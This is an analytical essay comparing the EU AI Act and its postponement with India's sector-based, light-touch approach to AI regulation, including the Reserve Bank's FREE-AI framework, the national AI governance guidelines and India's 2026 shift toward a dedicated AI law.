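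The GDPR has a longer record than the AI Act. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows that American investors' monthly deals in EU ventures fell from around 80 in 2014 to 50 after the law took effect, while their deals at home rose from 200 to about 350. European investors made fewer deals on both sides of the Atlantic, so European privacy rules may not be the whole explanation. An earlier review, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), called the evidence on whether the GDPR stifles innovation and small firms weak and inconclusive, but still predicted that the AI Act would raise barriers to entry. None of these figures shows large damage from the Act, though any companies it deterred people from founding would be hard to count.

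### Whether India should accept more risk

In his January 2025 column *The Report on AI Regulation*, Matthan argues that rich countries use AI to make a working society more efficient. He calls AI "a necessity" for India because it could extend the country's progress to people who have been left out. If AI is the only quick way to reach them, he thinks India should use it even at risks that richer countries would not accept.

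This argument has some merit. A health chatbot that gives bad advice one time in twenty would be a poor substitute for a doctor, but it might be much better than nothing in a village without one. An Indian regulator who applied a standard from a country with plenty of doctors could keep the chatbot from people who would benefit from it.

But the risk of errors falls on the people a system judges rather than on India as a whole. These are often the same poor people Matthan wants to help. The company that launches the system gets the revenue, and a government department may save money. The families in Telangana who lost their subsidised rice had no say in whether the state used the software. A villager who asks a chatbot about a rash has at least chosen to use it, though perhaps without knowing how often it is wrong. Matthan does not distinguish between these situations or discuss consent in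 his column.

The Act applies many of its strictest duties to AI that people cannot easily refuse. Software that decides who qualifies for public benefits is high-risk, while a chatbot that advises farmers on pests would normally not be. Some of the high-risk categories are too wide. Meyers gives the example of education, where all AI that evaluates learning outcomes counts as high-risk even if it could do a lot of good. India might reasonably draw the line between high-risk and other AI somewhere else.

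A country that takes more risk for the common good also has a stronger reason to compensate the people harmed by it, which requires finding out who caused the harm. The government report that Matthan was reviewing proposed giving everyone involved in building and using AI a permanent identity and tracking their activities through the "consent artefact", a digital record that Indians use to authorise the sharing of their data. Matthan objected that this would undermine a system built for privacy, and that it would not work because the firms that manage consent cannot see the data passing through. His objection is persuasive, and it shows that he does not accept every risk for the sake of AI. But he does not suggest another way to establish who is liable.

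### What the postponement shows

The Digital Omnibus gives companies sixteen more months to comply with the rules for listed high-risk uses, and twelve more for AI inside regulated products. It also simplifies some obligations for smaller organisations, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry thinks the EU's deregulation is too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, believes the high-risk rules demand too much and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

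The delay does show that the EU did things in the wrong order, because it set a deadline for companies before the technical standards were ready. This is probably hardest on small firms, which have less money for lawyers to interpret general duties. Bruegel also warned in 2024 that the Commission's new AI Office would have limited resources and more than a dozen detailed acts and guidelines to produce. Meyers worries that national authorities will interpret the Act differently from one another, as they did with the GDPR.

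The delay is much weaker evidence that the duties are wrong or have harmed innovation, because they had not yet applied to anyone. The delay also does not answer Matthan's objection about foresight. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had called for a pause, but Schrepel replies that a pause does not make a rigid law more flexible.

*EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, opposes postponement. It argues that the Act would reduce Europe's reliance on American technology companies, provided the EU also reforms its capital markets, a large reform it has been attempting for years.

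Mazzini now says he would start sector by sector, with a few clearly defined high-risk uses and "real, courageous exemptions" for small companies, and test the oversight system as it grew. He says in Brighteye's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* that he still believes in regulating AI. If India adopts binding rules for AI, it would be better to finish the standards before setting a deadline.

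### The case for acting before an accident

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has defended the Act throughout the autumn of 2026. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that she considers the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents. In an interview covered by InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026), she warned that fierce competition could lead companies to release products they have not tested enough. She also said that some models are now so powerful that they are increasingly difficult to evaluate. This is a reason to require testing before release, but it also makes the tests less certain to find problems.

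Virkkunen expects countries that now refuse to regulate AI to change their minds fairly soon. In September she said that the United States was getting the same protections through its courts and state laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*. The American example supports the EU's aims better than its method of regulating in advance, because courts usually act after harm and often apply older law, much as Matthan recommends.

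Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Act's passage through the European Parliament, is less satisfied with the current rules. He spoke to Jahangir about the gaps left by the withdrawal of the liability directive and the case for a new attempt. On the same programme, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, said that Benifei and other members of the Parliament had seen such gaps in the recent incidents. People and businesses lack full protection when a large AI company's experiment harms them. Benifei would therefore keep the Act's duties, which apply before any harm occurs, and add liability for harm afterwards. Matthan was wary of both in his 2023 column.

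Sunil Mittal, chairman of the Indian telecoms company Bharti Airtel, said in October 2026 that it would be "foolish" to wait for an accident before regulating. Rediff's *Bharti Airtel Chairman Calls For Urgent AI Regulation Before Accidents Occur* (2026) reports that he wants a global framework like the one for aviation. The comparison works well for an AI agent that could disable a power grid, where one failure might do great damage and be hard to undo, but less well for a wrongly refused loan, which a lender can put right once somebody finds the error. Matthan may agree about the worst cases, since his November 2024 column ran under a call for "tight controls against major harms".

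Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive who now invests in technology companies, sharply criticises the Act but supports binding rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* that Clegg called the Act a "dog's dinner". He thinks lawmakers should have paused after ChatGPT's release to ask whether they needed a different law, and that the one they passed could put European AI companies at a significant disadvantage. He also said voluntary measures by the labs would not work. He wants baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for everybody, though not necessarily tests before release. Such standards would be much lighter than the Act but would still go further than the non-binding guidelines Matthan helped to write.

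## The light-touch, sector-by-sector oversight Matthan prefers

Those guidelines are the latest version of a scheme that Matthan first outlined in 2023, borrowing from Britain. In March of that year the UK government published a white paper with five non-binding principles for AI, including fairness and transparency, and asked existing regulators to apply them. Matthan liked the idea of letting regulators work out what the principles meant in the fields they already knew, and he advised India to do the same.

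In his January 2025 column, *The Report on AI Regulation*, Matthan endorsed a government report's proposals for a committee of ministries to coordinate policy and a secretariat to give technical advice. He also agreed with the report that the main purpose of reporting AI incidents should be to prevent further harm, not to find fault.

He has not set all this out as one procedure, but the pieces fit together. In the case of the lender whose model rejects one religious community, they would work roughly like this:

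1. The government publishes broad principles, one of which is that AI should treat people fairly.
2. The Reserve Bank decides what fairness requires of lenders and enforces it with the powers it already has.
3. The lender discovers the pattern in its refusals and reports it, knowing that the report alone will not bring a penalty.
4. The technical secretariat works out what went wrong.
5. The coordinating committee passes the lesson on to other regulators, such as the one for insurance, whose companies may use similar models.

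As an example of the last step, Matthan suggests that if somebody uses AI to generate misleading advertisements for financial products, others will probably use the same technique elsewhere.

How light this oversight is depends almost entirely on the second step, because a central bank can be as strict with lenders as it chooses. The third step is the weakest because a lender can only report patterns it has looked for. The scheme also needs a regulator for every field, and India has no recruitment regulator comparable to the Reserve Bank, so a job applicant whose CV an algorithm rejects would have little to rely on beyond the principles.

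Britain kept the approach but began to doubt that it was enough. In the white paper, the government already expected that Parliament might later oblige regulators to take account of the principles. In February 2024 the government confirmed the non-statutory approach, asked the main regulators to publish their plans and gave them £10 million to build expertise. The Labour government elected that July promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, though it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Its plan would have added these requirements to the model Matthan admired, while still leaving most uses of AI to sector regulators.

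### The regulatory assembly index

By March 2025 Matthan had doubts about relying on principles alone. In his column *Assembly Theory*, he writes that he has long argued for rules based on principles, but that modern technologies are so complex and interconnected that abstract principles "may not be enough". The column is about regulating technology in general and doesn't mention AI or the EU.

Matthan borrows his solution from a paper by the chemist Leroy Cronin, which describes an object by its "assembly index", the number of steps needed to build it from simpler parts. In Matthan's example, his grandmother's biryani, with five pages of ingredients and eight techniques, has a higher index than a five-ingredient version made in a pressure cooker. He would give each technology a regulatory assembly index, based on its complexity and how much its components depend on one another, and regulate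 it accordingly.

| Index | Matthan's examples | Oversight he suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Mobile apps, video games | Light rules on basic safety and accountability |
| Medium | Online shopping and ride-hailing platforms | Possibly mandatory risk assessments and defined duties about harm |
| High | Aadhaar (India's digital identity system), digital payments | Possibly testing before launch, continuous monitoring and structured accountability |

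Testing before launch is ex ante regulation, and so is a mandatory risk assessment if a company must complete it first. Matthan therefore accepts some control in advance, at least for the most complex systems. He disagrees with the EU partly about how to choose those systems, since the Act mostly grades AI by its use and he would grade technology by its complexity.

A model's complexity is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Suppose a lender trains a small model on old repayment records, using only five facts about each applicant, including their postal code. The model is so simple that it would have a low index and need only light rules, but it could still deny credit to a whole neighbourhood. The Act treats such a model as high-risk because of how the lender uses it.

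Matthan's own examples don't follow his measure closely either. A large online game that handles payments, private messages and millions of simultaneous players is more complex than most lending software, yet he puts video games in the bottom group. Aadhaar belongs at the top mainly because so many people depend on it. He seems to sort systems partly by what is at stake, which is closer to the EU's approach than the index suggests.

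It is also unclear whether the regulator should count the model an app runs on when another company built that model. An app that makes fake nude images may be a little code on top of a large model of this kind. Counting the model would move nearly every app that uses generative AI towards the top group, but leaving it out would put the fake-nude app in the same group as games.

The index makes more sense for general-purpose models, which have no single use to grade. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is similar, since it measures the computing used to build a model, and it has some of the same faults.

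The other half of Matthan's proposal is better. He notes that social media apps start simple and add features until they are bloated, and he wants regulators to review a product at "key milestones" and make small corrections as it grows. A start-up would avoid heavy duties on its first day, and the regulator would not have to predict what the product will become. But somebody would need a duty to report when a product reaches a milestone. An AI model can also become more capable when its developer trains the same design for longer, without adding any component that would raise its index.

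### The Reserve Bank's framework for finance

Matthan had a chance to put his ideas into practice when the Reserve Bank of India appointed him to an eight-member committee on AI in finance. The *FREE-AI Committee Report*, published in August 2025, sets out seven principles, which it calls sutras: trust is the foundation; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. The third applies only when "all other things" are equal, so it is not a licence to ignore risk.

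In *Free-AI* (2025), Matthan stressed that the committee, unlike most AI frameworks in his view, had not focused solely on risk. The committee proposed an initial 5,000 crore rupees (50 billion) for shared data, computing power and innovation, and a further 1,000 crore a year for five years.

Its 26 recommendations nevertheless include a risk framework that looks fairly European. Each financial institution would adopt an AI policy, approved by its board, that sorts uses into low, medium and high risk. Summarising documents is an example of low risk, a customer chatbot of medium risk and credit underwriting of high risk. The lender in the example would have to:

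- check the model for bias before launch, using a team independent of the one that built it;
- attack its own system to find faults, a practice called red teaming, at least twice a year;
- keep an inventory of its AI systems that supervisors can inspect;
- tell customers when they are dealing with AI and let them take a problem to a person;
- have outside experts audit its high-risk or complex systems.

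This is grading by use, whereas Matthan had proposed grading by complexity five months earlier. It also fits awkwardly with his complaint in January 2025 about a "Western risk-focused approach". He may not have agreed with every line of the report, but he wrote that all the committee's members were proud of it. The recommendations differ from the Act in two main ways. They place the duties on the lender, whereas the EU places most of them on the company that makes the software, and they bind nobody until a regulator adopts them.

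Matthan had feared in 2023 that liability would stop developers from working, and the committee also found a sensible compromise on this. A lender must always compensate customers for their losses, however unpredictable its model was. But if the lender had followed the safeguards, the supervisor should give it a chance to correct a first failure before imposing penalties. A lender that committed repeated breaches or was grossly negligent would lose this protection.

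The committee's treatment of small loans is more debatable. It wants lighter compliance for AI that brings poor people into the financial system, and gives loans under 100,000 rupees as an example. It says the decisions must still be explainable enough to rule out direct and indirect discrimination, which would cover a model that uses postal codes as a stand-in for religion. But checking for indirect discrimination is much of the work, so it is hard to see how a lender could meet that condition and still save much effort.

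The Reserve Bank's surveys show why voluntary good practice would not be enough. Of 127 institutions that used AI, 35% tested for bias and fairness, and only during development. Just 18% kept audit logs and 14% carried out regular audits. Most of these firms could not reliably report a biased model because they would not know they had one. The industry also seems to want clearer rules, since 85% of respondents to one of the Bank's surveys saw a need for a regulatory framework.

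The Reserve Bank has since begun to act. Nadkarni reports that in early June 2026 it gave banks and other firms it regulates until the end of the month to submit assessments of their exposure to cyberattacks that use advanced AI. On 24 June it published draft guidance for banks and finance companies on managing the risks of models, including AI models they buy from others. The draft makes boards responsible for oversight and requires human intervention in high-risk decisions, according to Outlook Business' *Why RBI wants banks to put tighter checks on AI use*.

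The Reserve Bank moved from a committee report to draft rules in under a year, without a new statute, which is good evidence for Matthan's view that an existing regulator can deal with AI. It is also the easiest case, because the Reserve Bank licenses the firms, inspects them and can punish them. Tandon (2026), who works for a firm that advises shareholders, suggests that companies in any industry could use the papers from the Reserve Bank and the securities regulator as a starting point, but nobody would inspect a hospital or a recruitment agency to check whether it had done so.

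### The guidelines for the rest of the economy

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) extend the same seven principles to every sector. Matthan wrote that the drafting committee chose them unanimously. He pointed out that the document contains only recommendations and that the government must decide what to do with them.

The guidelines repeat his argument about existing law, including his example of deepfakes that impersonate people. They conclude that India does not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given the current assessment of risks. But they are more cautious than his December 2024 column, and call for an urgent review of gaps in existing law. For example, India bans telling parents the sex of a foetus, to prevent sex-selective abortion. AI that analyses medical scans could be misused to reveal the sex, and the committee wants the government to check whether the law covers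 this. The guidelines also say that the IT Act needs amending to clarify who is responsible for what AI systems generate.

The institutions resemble those Matthan endorsed in January 2025. An AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, with advice from a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards. Sector regulators would keep the power to enforce the law. A national database would collect reports of AI incidents, and companies could submit them without the threat of penalties.

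The new duties are voluntary for most companies. Companies would publish transparency reports, certify their own systems and follow industry codes, and the government could reward them with public recognition, technical help or access to regulatory sandboxes. These incentives may not change behavior much, because careful companies might do all this anyway and careless ones may not mind losing a certificate.

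The drafters answer that voluntary measures are a first stage. They expect some to become mandatory as the industry matures, with sector regulators enforcing them. They also say that high-risk applications in fields such as health and finance may need additional safeguards sooner. Experience with voluntary codes would provide the evidence for binding rules. This is reasonable, but the guidelines set no test for when the industry is mature enough. The evidence would also come disproportionately from companies that volunteered, which are probably not the ones causing most of the harm.

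The remedies are also weak. The guidelines recommend that organisations using AI provide a complaints procedure in several languages, respond within a reasonable time and protect people from retaliation. They also propose making such procedures mandatory. But the organisation that made the decision would handle the complaint, and the guidelines create no new body to hear an appeal. Someone who suspects discrimination would still have to rely on a sector regulator or a court.

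The largest gap is in oversight of the state, because sector regulators supervise companies and generally have no authority over a police force or a welfare department. The guidelines would train officials to buy and use AI responsibly, and the Governance Group would oversee public and private initiatives. These measures would have done little to help the widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice. Pattanaik wants any Indian law to hold the state to the same standard as business. The EU Act already treats many police and welfare uses as high-risk, though with exceptions for law enforcement.

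The drafters could reply that the constitution binds the state and that courts enforce it, and Indian courts have been active. Nadkarni recounts that in July 2026 the Supreme Court set aside the orders of two company-law tribunals because the orders relied on precedents that AI had invented. But somebody in that case could look up the precedents and find that they did not exist, while a family that loses its rations because of a faulty database match has much less information with which to challenge the error.

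### Keeping the rules up to date

Matthan's strongest reason for preferring guidelines is that a government can revise them quickly. Schrepel's triggers for revising the Act, such as a rise in reported incidents, would make legislation quick to revise too.

The Act can already adapt to some extent. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list without new legislation, though only within the eight areas the Act names, such as employment and education. It can also remove uses, and it must consider every year whether the list and the bans need changing. A new ban requires amending the Act itself, as the ban on AI-generated sexual images did. The main difference from Schrepel's plan is that the Commission decides whether the evidence justifies a change, whereas under his plan the evidence would make a change mandatory.

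The Indian guidelines call for periodic reviews but set neither dates nor triggers. Adding a trigger would be difficult because the number of reported incidents can rise either when AI causes more harm or when companies report more honestly, which a database without penalties is meant to encourage. If more reports automatically led to stricter rules, companies would have a reason to stop reporting.

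Sandboxes are another way to learn before fixing a rule, but the word covers quite different arrangements:

- The Reserve Bank's committee proposed one that offers data and computing power for building and testing models, with no relaxation of the rules. Firms could still apply to the bank's existing sandbox for that.
- The national guidelines would give companies "reasonable legal immunities" if they publish what they tested, which safeguards they used and what risks they found.
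- The EU Act requires member states to provide sandboxes. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith escapes fines, but must still compensate anyone it harms.

The EU version protects the public better than a general immunity would, and it is close to the liability rule that Matthan's finance committee recommended. India could adopt it without copying the rest of the Act. The requirement to publish results is also a good idea, and the EU could adopt it, since other companies and regulators learn little from an experiment whose results stay private.

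### India's change of course

There was little time to see whether the guidelines worked. In February 2026 an official summary, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), still described the Governance Group and the expert committee as recommendations. On 11 June the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a law specifically for AI, only seven months after his ministry had published a document saying it did not.

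S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, had signed the guidelines' foreword, which praised their "agile and flexible" design. In 2026 he said that the existing IT rules might no longer be sufficient, according to Free Press Journal's *Time To Think Of Dedicated Law To Regulate AI*. In July he told an interviewer that India needed guardrails that AI platforms "must follow", a clear departure from voluntary measures. He also said that regulation should not stifle innovation, according to IANS's report of the interview.

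This does not fully reverse the guidelines, which rejected a law only for the time being. Their long-term plan included drafting new laws as risks and capabilities changed, though the drafters probably did not expect this to happen within a year.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. It would be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). The guidelines use that term for building legal requirements into software so that a system complies automatically. Matthan is enthusiastic about the method and has written a book about it, but in *The Report on AI Regulation* he had already warned the government against using its "techno-legal hammer" on every regulatory problem. Software can much more easily enforce a rule about who may see a customer's data than decide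 whether a refusal was fair.

The form of the law is still undecided. Nadkarni thought in July that the government might include it in its long-planned overhaul of the IT Act, which would fit Matthan's preference for amending old statutes. A short law could also give sector regulators clearer powers and cover the police, welfare departments and employers that no such regulator supervises. That would keep most of his scheme, but it would be an AI statute, which he objects to.

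On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the IT ministry attributed the paper's delay to developments in advanced models, amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The delay fits Matthan's 2023 warning that AI would change faster than lawmakers could write rules for it.
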